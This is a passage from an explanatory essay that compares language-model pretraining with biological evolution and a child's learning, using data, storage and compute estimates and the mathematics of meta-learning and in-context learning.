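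A learner's actions can matter even when it learns without rewards. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used head-mounted eye trackers to record where toddlers looked, then trained networks on the centre of the toddlers' field of view. A few minutes of this experience were enough for the networks to learn strong representations of objects. Simulating other ways of looking at the same surroundings produced weaker representations. The networks learned by self-supervision, as Cusack and colleagues propose for infants, but the toddlers had chosen what to look at. In ordinary pretraining, the network has no influence on which picture it receives next.

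### Genes as the program, synapses as the weights

Pretraining can be compared to a child's learning without appealing to a helpless stage. A simpler argument for the comparison extends Wang's division between nature and nurture to the learning rule. Engineers fix the architecture and the learning rule before training, just as genes determine the brain's main connections and how synapses respond to activity. Training then changes only the weights, as experience changes the synapses, so it corresponds to an individual's learning. Zador's genomic bottleneck supports this division because it leaves many connections to be set by general growth rules or experience.

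Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, developed this mapping in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He treats evolution as an outer search over architectures, learning rules and reward functions, and a human lifetime as a single training run of the resulting design. As in Pope's account, the closest thing in AI to this outer search is engineers' design work, so pretraining corresponds to the lifetime.

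Byrnes estimates that about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that the outputs of these parts are of no use to the animal at first and become useful only through learning. The remaining parts, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain circuits that the genes build for particular jobs. These circuits supply hunger, pain and other signals that steer the learning, and they can run simple behaviours from birth. One of them, the superior colliculus, processes visual input separately from the visual cortex. A newborn animal that reacts to something it sees may therefore be using a brainstem circuit while its cortex still has almost everything to learn.

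The orderly connections in newborns are directly relevant to this claim, because a network with random weights has nothing like the map of the limbs in a preterm baby's cortex. Much of this evidence is consistent with Byrnes's account, which counts the large-scale wiring between regions as part of the architecture and allows for learning before birth. A fetus moves, feels and hears, which could shape its cortex. Byrnes also uses "from scratch" to describe how useful a region's outputs are, and a region with orderly wiring can still produce nothing useful.

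Evidence that a piece of cortex did useful work before any activity could have trained it would count against Byrnes's hypothesis. The scans of two-month-olds cannot provide that evidence. Spelke's newly hatched chicks come closer, because they perceived a partly hidden triangle as whole without ever having seen one object hide another. But Byrnes could attribute this ability to circuits outside the regions that learn from scratch. His hypothesis is hard to refute by observing behaviour alone, since an experimenter would also have to find out which part of the brain produced the behaviour.

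The evidence counts more strongly against simply equating a newborn with a randomly initialised network. Wang avoids part of the problem by counting much of the initialisation as nature, but the starting weights of most networks are random and contain no map of a body. A closer model of a newborn would start with some connections already organised. Cusack and colleagues themselves say researchers still need to understand how innate structure affects infants' learning.

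Byrnes also doubts that pretraining on text resembles what happens in a brain. By learning to predict what people write, a language model becomes able to write it, but a child who learns to predict that her father will shout at the dog does not start shouting at the dog herself. People's expectations are separate from their actions, and rewards help to connect the two. Byrnes's mapping therefore supports comparing the weights to what a child learns, but it does not support comparing how a language model and a child come to act.

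### Training on what a child gets

If pretraining corresponds to childhood, an experiment that uses a network to study how children learn has to give it roughly the same amount and kind of input as a child gets. A model trained on much of the internet may master grammar, but this doesn't show that a child could learn it from the speech around her. If a network learned grammar from a child's input, that would show that the input contains enough information for a learner with that architecture, though it would not prove that children learn in the same way.

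Researchers can now use head cameras to record roughly what a child sees. Yuan's *Beyond learnability* discusses a study in which Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on recordings made for one or two hours a week from three children between 6 and 31 months old. Without labels, these networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of networks trained with the same methods on ImageNet, a large collection of clear photographs. Yuan thinks this challenges the view that children need innate constraints to learn what objects look like. However, the engineers gave some of the networks a useful assumption about objects by training them to treat cropped or rotated versions of a picture as the same thing.

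Children's views differ from photographs in content as well as quality. A baby in a high chair sees the same spoon from many angles, mostly against the same kitchen. According to the International Congress of Infant Studies blog, networks typically learn from a few views of very many objects, while infants see many views of the same few. Yuan notes that the networks trained on children's recordings were less focused on single objects and more sensitive to the background. She also suggests that infants' blurry vision may help them find the overall shapes that different views share. These differences challenge any use of a standard image collection as a substitute for what infants see, but they don't refute the proposal by Cusack and colleagues.

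O'Doherty and colleagues tested whether training a network on what a child sees makes it more like an infant's brain by comparing two networks with the same architecture. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and CVCL from 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances recorded by one young child's head camera. CVCL matched activity in two-month-olds' ventral visual cortex better, while CLIP was the better match for adults. This is what we would expect if pretraining resembles a child's learning, but the training sets differed in size as well as content, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Another limitation is that CVCL learned to match pictures with words, which two-month-olds can hardly do.

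Recent attempts to train vision-language models in this way have had mixed results. *BabyVLM-V2* describes a compact model, pretrained from scratch on infant-centred recordings, that beat OpenAI's older GPT-4o on some tasks adapted from tests for young children. The developers had converted the recordings into image-utterance pairs and conversations, so the model's input was more orderly than a baby's. Lin, Rust and colleagues found in their EgoBabyVLM project that current methods depend on data in which words and pictures match closely. The methods failed to make use of ordinary first-person recordings, where people often talk about something that is not in view, even though children learn to talk under these conditions.

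The best-known experiment of this kind in language is the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Cusack and colleagues assume a baby hears a million words a month, and at that rate it would take a little over eight years to hear 100 million words and ten months to hear 10 million. The organisers supply a mixture that includes speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles and children's books. They test the models on tasks such as answering questions and on grammar, for example by checking whether a model gives "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps".

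In the first round, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. They used an improved version of BERT, a network that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly helped little or not at all. The winner of the 2024 round was trained both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. That year, no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models, and models trained with more computation tended to score higher.

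These successes show that a network can learn much of English grammar from a child-sized amount of text. But the text is less like a child's input than its size suggests, because it is already divided into words, lacks sound, and includes written material that no toddler reads. Early entrants could also train on it as many times as they liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes over the data and added a track in which a model can learn by interacting with a larger one. This interaction restores some of the feedback that Zettersten and colleagues consider essential. However, a parent's replies usually come while the child is looking at something or reaching for it, which a model that only exchanges text cannot do.

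## Data, stored information and compute: where pretraining falls between the two

BabyLM limits its entrants to about as much text as a child might hear. Commercial developers use far more, which makes pretraining harder to compare to a child's learning. The amount of information a trained model can store poses a similar problem for the comparison to evolution. Both problems rest on simple arithmetic, though some of the inputs are much more certain than others.

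### Words heard and words read

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, compare two figures. A typical child in the United States has heard fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on as many as 15 trillion tokens:

15 trillion tokens ÷ 100 million words = 150,000 tokens per word

The training set contained about 110,000 times as many words as the child heard, using the common rule of thumb that four tokens make three words. If a child hears 100 million words in twelve years, hearing the whole training set at that rate would take about 1.3 million years, several times as long as modern humans have existed. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's figure of 2,855 years was for GPT-3's smaller training set and a reader who never stopped.

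The two bodies of language also differ in content. Llama 3's training text covers dozens of languages, and 17 per cent of it is computer code. As Wilcox and colleagues point out, such collections probably also include linguistics textbooks that discuss the sentences researchers use to test a model's grammar, whereas children learn grammar without that help.

Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second would need almost four months without sleep to collect as many. He concludes that children don't learn categories mainly from labels, but accepts that their senses give them a very large amount of unlabelled input. Counting hours of vision instead of words would therefore give a very different ratio.

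A defender of the childhood reading can reply that pretraining still resembles a child's learning, and that the ratio may show only that gradient descent learns less from each sentence than a child does. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't make large models better evidence of what a child could learn from the speech around her. It also leaves open why the child needs so little language. Her brain may have a better learning rule, or the sights and sounds that come with the words may help. She may also have inherited a head start, in which case a model has to acquire during pretraining some of what evolution gave her.

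Evolution drew on far more data. Zador writes of "countless quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody can convert their lives into tokens, so we can't calculate an exact ratio, but the amount of data used in pretraining clearly fits the comparison with evolution better than the comparison with a child's learning.

### A genome and a file of weights

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

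3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

The larger open-weight models of 2026 have about a trillion weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much as the genome.

These figures are capacities, which are only upper limits on useful information. A network with random weights takes up the same 2 terabytes before it has learned anything. Trained weights also contain a lot of redundancy. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, engineers can often remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Here that would leave 200 gigabytes, still about 260 times the size of the genome, plus a record of which weights remain. The genome's 775 megabytes also overstate the information for building the brain, since they include the instructions for every other organ. A bigger genome doesn't mean a more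 intelligent animal either, as the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

Even with these allowances, the difference counts against the evolution reading. Comparing the weights with a newborn's brain instead of its genome would not remove the difference, because a growing brain cannot add to the information that selection left in the genome. Chance, the egg cell and conditions in the womb also shape a newborn's wiring, but the part that comes from selection through DNA cannot exceed 775 megabytes, however many synapses the baby has.

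### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

Zador's genomic bottleneck argument starts from abilities that animals don't have to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador infers that much of this behaviour is wired into the brain from the start, and that the genome must somehow specify the wiring.

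A small animal's genome could list the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would take 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough for more than 2,000 such tables.

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

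10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude", a factor of a million, but the exact factor doesn't affect his conclusion that the genome must contain rules instead of a list. A rule can be much shorter than what it produces. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

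A list of the brain's connections would also be about 230 times as large as the trillion-weight model. This ratio is less meaningful than it looks, because the 37 bits for each synapse record where the connection goes, while the 16 bits for each weight record only its strength, since the model's architecture already fixes where its connections go. A simpler comparison is the number of connections: the brain has about 100 synapses for every weight in the model.

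The genome can supply less than a thousandth of one per cent of the information in a list of the brain's connections. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, although the same gap could suggest that people learn nearly everything they know. Which conclusion is right depends on how much a short set of rules can achieve. Many of the brain's connections may be redundant, or may follow a repeated pattern that a few rules can describe. It takes an experiment to find out how much ability survives this compression, because it can't be worked out from the number of bits alone.

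### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) carried out such an experiment in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a large network to represent the brain and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each unit in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules on the surface of a nerve cell. The small network took the labels of two units as input and output the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connection produced the whole large network. Each layer of the large network had its own small network.

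The program first trains the large network briefly on a task. It then adjusts the small network to approximate the resulting weights, replaces the large network's weights with this approximation and starts again. After hundreds of rounds, the researchers tested how well the large network performed with weights generated entirely by the small one.

In the first test, the large network had about 636,000 parameters and had to recognise handwritten digits. It got 10 per cent right with random weights, the same as guessing, and about 98 per cent after full training. A "genome" 322 times smaller than the network produced weights that got 94 per cent right before any further training, and one 1,038 times smaller produced weights that got 79 per cent right. The second test used colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and a network of about 1.4 million weights. A genome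 92 times smaller than this network gave 76 per cent correct before further training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

After its head start, the network improved on the photographs at the same rate as a network that had reached the same score from random weights, so the head start did not make it learn faster.

The researchers had also hoped that compression would keep what is generally useful and discard task-specific details, but the results were mixed. A network whose weights came from the digit genome was slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes than one that started with random weights. The genome from the colour photographs prepared a network for reading house numbers as well as copying all the original weights did, while passing on 92 times fewer numbers. In a simulation of a running animal, ordinary training often produced odd solutions such as sliding along upside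 down. Compression removed these, and the animal then adapted faster to stronger gravity.

The method is clearly flawed as a model of evolution because it writes what the large network has learned back into the genome, which doesn't happen in animals. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution, because selection can gradually build in a behaviour that animals benefit from learning quickly. The greatest compression, about 4,000 times in a video game, is also far below the 600,000 times that a human brain would need. Larger networks might compress further, because doubling the number of units adds only one binary digit to each label, but this doesn't show how well a brain-sized network grown from such a small genome would work.

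The experiment shows that a small amount of stored information can hold a lot of ability, so the genome's size doesn't prove that newborns start with little. It also suggests that a pretrained network that had gone through a similar bottleneck would be a better stand-in for a newborn than an ordinary pretrained model. Such a network would fit the comparison with evolution more closely.

### How fast selection can write

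The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can store, and selection can add information only at a limited rate. If selection keeps the better half of each generation's offspring, it adds at most about one bit per generation, because it makes one choice between two halves. For a useful gene variant to replace another, animals that carry the old one have to leave fewer descendants, and a population can withstand only so many such losses. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) used this limit to calculate a more realistic rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits (about 12 megabytes) since animals diversified in the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago.

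Sexual reproduction can raise the limit. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay analysed a simple model of a population in which every good gene adds equally to fitness. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. Sex mixes the parents' genes, so selection can act on many of them at once, and the gain can reach roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a genome of 6.2 billion bits, this is about 79,000 bits per generation.

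The choice between these figures matters a great deal for abilities that only humans have. If modern humans have existed for 300,000 years and a generation lasts 20 years, selection has acted on them for 15,000 generations. At Kimura's rate, it could have added about 4,400 bits to the genome, roughly half a kilobyte. MacKay's limit allows almost 150 megabytes, but only under ideal conditions that real populations don't meet. Anything innate and recent in humans, such as a language faculty, therefore probably consists of small changes to much older circuits. Abilities that we share with other animals, such as seeing objects, had far longer to evolve.

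Pretraining stores information much faster than natural selection does. A trillion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about one bit of storage for every token. At Kimura's rate, selection takes more than three generations to store one bit.

### Computation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* estimated the computation behind human intelligence to predict how much developers would need to train an AI that could transform society. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that she treated the brain as a proof of concept. If a certain amount of computation was enough to "train" the brain, a similar amount might be enough for a machine. It was unclear what to count as the brain's training, so she considered six answers, including one human lifetime and the whole of evolution since the first neurons.

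The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a lifetime, Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied this by 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) to get 10²⁴ FLOP. For evolution, according to the AI safety centre CeSIA, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm on average. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

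The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This equals 500 of Cotra's lifetimes but only one part in 200 trillion of her figure for evolution. The number of lifetimes is very uncertain because estimates of the brain's speed vary widely. If the brain is a hundred times faster than Cotra assumed, the run equals 5 lifetimes, and if it is a hundred times slower, 50,000. The figure for evolution would have to be wrong by a much larger factor to change the comparison much. Estimates based on animals' energy use put its upper limit slightly lower, at 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, but including a simulation of the animals' surroundings would raise it.

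Cotra's evolution figure counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems did, although selection responded only to which animals left offspring. The figure is therefore closer to the compute needed to re-run evolution on computers than to the amount of work that selection did.

| | One person | Pretraining | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language data | Under 100 million words by adolescence | Up to 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | No comparable count |
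| Storage | 460 terabytes to list the brain's connections | 2 terabytes for a trillion weights | 775 megabytes in the genome |
| Computation | 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a whole training run (Grok 4) | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Evolution used an enormous amount of computation but stored very little information, while a person uses far less computation and stores far more. Pretraining falls between them on both measures. The amount of data it uses counts against likening it to a child's learning, and the amount of information it stores counts against likening it to evolution.

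The middle position also depends on developers' budgets. CeSIA puts the training computation of Google's earlier PaLM model at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A BabyLM entrant can pretrain a small network with much less than a lifetime's computation. All these developers use gradient descent to train networks to predict text, so a model's place between evolution and childhood reflects the size of its training run and doesn't show that pretraining mixes the two processes.

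### Amodei: a point on a scale

In 2019, Zador suggested that network training has to do the work of both evolution and learning, and wrote that it would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" to call supervised learning "supervised evolution". According to *Bio Anchors*, an account of the debate over Cotra's report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a related view. He placed the right comparison for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good things by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its data.

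Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave the fullest version of this view in February 2026. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked him why models need so much training if they are supposed to learn as people do. Amodei agreed that the difference is a real puzzle, since people never see trillions of words, but he thought it probably didn't matter in practice. He pointed out that models start from random weights, while a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning. He suggested that in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning.

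This placement doesn't predict much until someone estimates how far along the scale each process is. A rough estimate is possible for in-context learning. Amodei mentioned inputs of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At the rate Cusack and colleagues assume, a baby hears that many words in a little over three weeks. On this measure, a model should be able to learn from its input what a person picks up in a few weeks, such as how a new workplace does things, but not what takes years. Researchers could test this by giving a person and a model the same unfamiliar material and comparing how well each does afterwards.

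Patel objected that companies were building special training environments to teach models to use particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack, which he said would be unnecessary if models could learn on the job from their input. Amodei replied that the aim is not to teach every skill separately. He recalled that GPT-1, which learned from a narrow range of literary text, did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and began to generalise. He expects broader reinforcement learning to have the same effect. This prediction can be tested, but it doesn't depend on where pretraining falls between evolution and a child's learning, because someone who compares pretraining to childhood would also expect varied experience to help.

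### Sutskever: no human counterpart

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel then suggested two possible analogues, a person's first 13 to 18 years and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities with both and said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both of these", but he thought the differences were large.

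He distinguishes pretraining from childhood learning by depth as well as quantity. A fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but in his view knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. His example is a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. He considers several explanations for such failures, including narrow reinforcement learning, so they may not all come from pretraining.

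Sutskever suspects that evolution may have given us something pretraining doesn't easily provide. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions work like a value function, the part of some reinforcement learners that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known, and that evolution built this into us.

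If pretraining cannot supply such a sense of value, models should have trouble with long tasks that give little feedback along the way, even when they know all the relevant facts. Sutskever doesn't commit to this prediction, because he thinks good enough pretraining might supply that sense. His claim about depth is easier to test. Researchers could match models and teenagers on their knowledge of a subject, then compare their mistakes on unfamiliar problems that need the same knowledge. If models stopped making more basic mistakes than the teenagers, this reason for rejecting the analogy with childhood would no longer hold, even if the models still needed far more text.

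### Culture as a third comparison

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered, and that they are not early versions of minds. A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model similarly compresses what people have written and drawn into an imperfect summary. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

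Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the four authors, explains that ideas can pass from one person to another only through something outside the mind, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He defines a cultural technology as one that changes this process, as writing and sound recording did (Shalizi 2025). A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to think of large models as future agents with motives of their own.

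The cultural comparison, in which pretraining resembles compiling a library more than making a person, accounts well for both the amount of training data and the amount of stored information. A training set contains far more words than a child hears because it collects the work of millions of writers. The model stores far more than a genome, much as a library does, because it holds cultural knowledge that genes cannot carry, such as the names of capitals.

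Other facts fit the account by Farrell and colleagues less well. Unlike a library, a pretrained model can adapt to examples in its input. Their account also includes image and video models, but what a network learns about objects from video is not culture in the same sense as a language or a recipe.

From the cultural view, Farrell and colleagues predict that large models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Researchers can test this by sorting questions by how often similar material appears in that data. But lower accuracy on rarer material would not by itself favour the cultural view, because people also do better with what they have met often. The decline would have to be much steeper in models than in people with comparable knowledge.

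Their stronger claim, that larger models of the same kind will not become intelligent agents, is riskier. When a model solves a problem nobody had solved before, it cannot have looked up the answer in human writing. Such successes count against a simple comparison with a library, although they may owe more to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. They would be less surprising if pretraining were like evolution or a child's learning, since evolution and children both produce things they did not copy.

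## Meta-learning: how a slow process can produce a fast learner

Buckman's comparison of in-context learning to human learning works only if a slow process can produce a fast learner. Machine-learning researchers have studied this since the 1980s under the name meta-learning, or learning to learn. A slow outer loop shapes a system over many tasks, and a fast inner loop then learns each new task from a few examples. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as extracting general information that can serve as an inductive bias in new tasks. Evolution may do this for animals, and the mathematics of meta-learning makes the idea precise enough to check whether pretraining does it too.

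### Learning where to start

Suppose a network begins every task with the same weights w. In the inner loop it sees a few examples of task i and takes one step of gradient descent:

wᵢ = w − α ∇Lᵢ(w)

Here Lᵢ is the error on those examples and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights wᵢ on fresh examples of the same task. If Lᵢ* stands for the error on the fresh examples, the outer loop looks for the starting weights w that minimise

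the average over all tasks of Lᵢ*(wᵢ)

Ordinary training on the same mixture of tasks would minimise the average of Lᵢ(w), the error before any adaptation. Meta-learning differs mainly in measuring the error after adaptation.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) turned this goal into an algorithm, MAML. It starts from random weights and draws a batch of tasks. For each task, it copies the weights, applies the inner step to the copy and measures the copy's error on fresh examples. It then calculates how a small change to the original weights would have changed these errors, and adjusts the original weights to reduce them. It discards the copies, along with whatever they learned, and draws new tasks. In Pope's account of evolution, what individuals learn is lost in much the same way.

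One test of MAML used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own amplitude and horizontal shift, and a small network had to predict the wave's value at a given position. After training with MAML, the network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points came from one half of the range, it could predict the other half, so it had learned that such waves repeat. A network with ordinary pretraining on the same waves could not do this. The same position has a different value in each wave, so pretraining had given this network contradictory answers, and a few points were not enough to fit it to a particular wave.

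The advantage also appeared with photographs. Given one picture from each of five new categories, the network trained with MAML classified 48.7 per cent of further pictures correctly, against 28.9 per cent for a network pretrained conventionally and then fine-tuned. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Calculating the outer step in full requires tracking how a change in the starting weights alters the inner step. When Finn and colleagues left this part out, the score fell only to 48.1 per cent, so most of the benefit came from measuring the error after adaptation.

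### Starting weights as a prior

In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each task has its own parameters, all drawn from one common distribution. A learner that has seen many tasks can estimate this distribution and use it as the prior for the next task. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from data. Grant and colleagues showed that MAML does something very similar.

A network with a single weight shows why. Suppose the weight is the network's guess at some number, it starts at 10, and there is one observation, 20. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight a fifth of the way, to 12. A Bayesian would also arrive at 12 with a prior centred on 10 and an assumed observation variance four times that of the prior. The starting weight acts as the centre of the prior, and the size and number of the steps determine how strong the prior is. After five steps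 on the same observation, the weight would be at 16.7, as if the prior had been much weaker.

Grant and colleagues proved that the match is exact for linear regression with squared error. In ordinary nonlinear networks, a few steps still produce a compromise between the starting weights and the data, but not necessarily the one a Bayesian would judge most probable overall.

### Documents as tasks

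MAML needs somebody to divide the data into tasks. Text collections come with a division of their own, into documents, which differ in language, subject and style. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, a language model's total loss in pretraining is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each term of the loss measures the error on one token after the network has processed all the tokens before it. If we treat the document as a task, the earlier tokens are the training data and the next token is the fresh example. Pretraining minimises the average of this loss over many documents, which has the same form as the goal of the outer loop. The inner loop runs in the network's activations, the numbers its units compute from the current input, while the weights stay fixed. It also differs from MAML's inner loop because the loss includes the error at every stage of learning,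 from the first token, when the network has processed none of the document, to the last.

The two goals coincide if the process that produces each document first picks a task and then generates text from it, and if the network can carry the relevant information from early tokens to later ones. The best possible predictor then follows Bayes' rule: it weighs the possible tasks by how common they are and how well they explain the text so far, and averages their predictions. Bayes' rule doesn't have to be built in, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, and the frequencies of the tokens that follow a given opening already reflect which tasks tend to produce that opening.

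Shuffling the words of all the documents together would leave the earlier tokens with no information about the task, so the inner loop would have nothing to learn. The conventionally pretrained network in the sine-wave test was in much the same position, because it received one point at a time. If its input had included other points from the same wave, ordinary training would have favoured weights that used them. Whether plain pretraining amounts to meta-learning can therefore depend on which data the network receives together.

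### A predictor trained on coins

Imagine a large box of coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. A network receives a series of flips from one coin and has to predict each flip from the ones before. It trains on many such series from many coins, and each coin is a separate task.

Suppose the coins' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The best possible prediction for the next flip is then

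probability of heads = (heads + a) / (flips + a + b)

The two parameters work like heads and tails counted before the first flip. With a = b = 1, the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prediction after three heads in three flips is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 4/5. With a = b = 20, most of the coins are nearly fair, and the prediction after the same three flips is (3 + 20) / (3 + 40) = 23/43, or about 53 per cent.

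A network can arrive at these numbers without the formula. If the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of all series begin with three heads and a fifth begin with four. A network that matches these frequencies will, after three heads, predict a fourth with probability 1/5 ÷ 1/4 = 4/5.

The two predictors may have the same architecture and training procedure. They make different predictions after three identical flips only because they were trained on different coins, and each predictor's training distribution acts as its prior.

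Such a prior can also make predictions worse when a coin is unusual. Suppose a coin has landed heads 90 times in 100 flips. The predictor trained on evenly spread coins now gives heads a probability of 91/102, or 89 per cent, while the one trained on nearly fair coins gives only 110/140, or 79 per cent. If all the training coins had been perfectly fair, the best predictor would give one half whatever it saw. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly argues that in-context learning in language models cannot work well on tasks that are totally unrelated to those in pretraining.

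### Learning or recognition

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the description of pretraining as an outer loop in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They called the inner loop, which runs each time the model processes a sequence, "in-context learning". They pointed out that a single training sequence sometimes contains the same small task several times, so a model can use the earlier cases to predict the later ones.

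Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent. For most tasks the benefit of examples grew with model size, which the researchers took as a possible sign that larger models are better meta-learners. But a trivia example can only show the model what kind of answer to give to a different question, so this gain may involve little new learning. In a footnote, the researchers left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, and used "meta-learning" to cover both.

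The coin example shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Suppose the training set contained only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. After three heads, the second kind is 64 times as likely as the first, and the best prediction for another head is 79 per cent, almost the same as the 4/5 above. But with a fair coin, the two predictors soon differ. The one trained on coins with evenly spread biases settles near one half, while the other keeps leaning towards 20 or 80 per cent because it can only recognise the kinds of coin in its training set.

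Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the networks on linear functions of varying diversity. When the functions had little diversity, the networks could learn a new one in context only if it resembled those in training, but with more diversity they switched to a solution that worked across the whole space of linear functions. The same training method can thus produce either a narrow learner or a more general one, depending on how diverse the training tasks are.

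Chan and colleagues (2022) make the broader claim in their title, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. More recent theory suggests that no single kind of data is best for everything. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), heavier-tailed distributions, which give more weight to rare cases, help a model pick the right task from its input, especially when conditions have changed since training. But they also make it generalise worse if training data is limited.

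A transformer that succeeds on a new linear function has already been trained on many other linear functions. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) makes a similar observation about networks that learn to solve problems by combining known parts in new ways. The outer loop has trained on many problems of the same sort, though the specific problem may be new to the inner loop. The inner loop is still a real learning process, since its procedure can have a different learning rate from gradient descent and biases that gradient descent lacks. Humans are in the same position if evolution prepared them for the kinds of problems they meet.

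Other evidence suggests that models do more than look up a known task. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues interpreted in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning and found that the two behave similarly in several respects on real tasks. In an experiment described in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 received several learning problems in a row in one input. It did better on the last than on the first, apparently because it had adjusted its prior to the earlier problems. In the coin example, this would be like inferring after several coins that most coins in the box are fair.

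Researchers still disagree about how much the word "learning" should cover. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to its context and learn from it, whatever its architecture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls both the usual training pipeline and in-context learning "static" forms of meta-learning. One reason is that examples in the input leave the weights unchanged. (The survey also labels the loops the other way round from the GPT-3 paper, with the pretrained model as the inner loop.)

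This lack of lasting change weakens the comparison with lifetime learning more than the doubt about recognition does, because animals keep much of what they learn. MAML's inner step does change the weights, so it is closer to animal learning in this respect.

### A prior made from artificial languages

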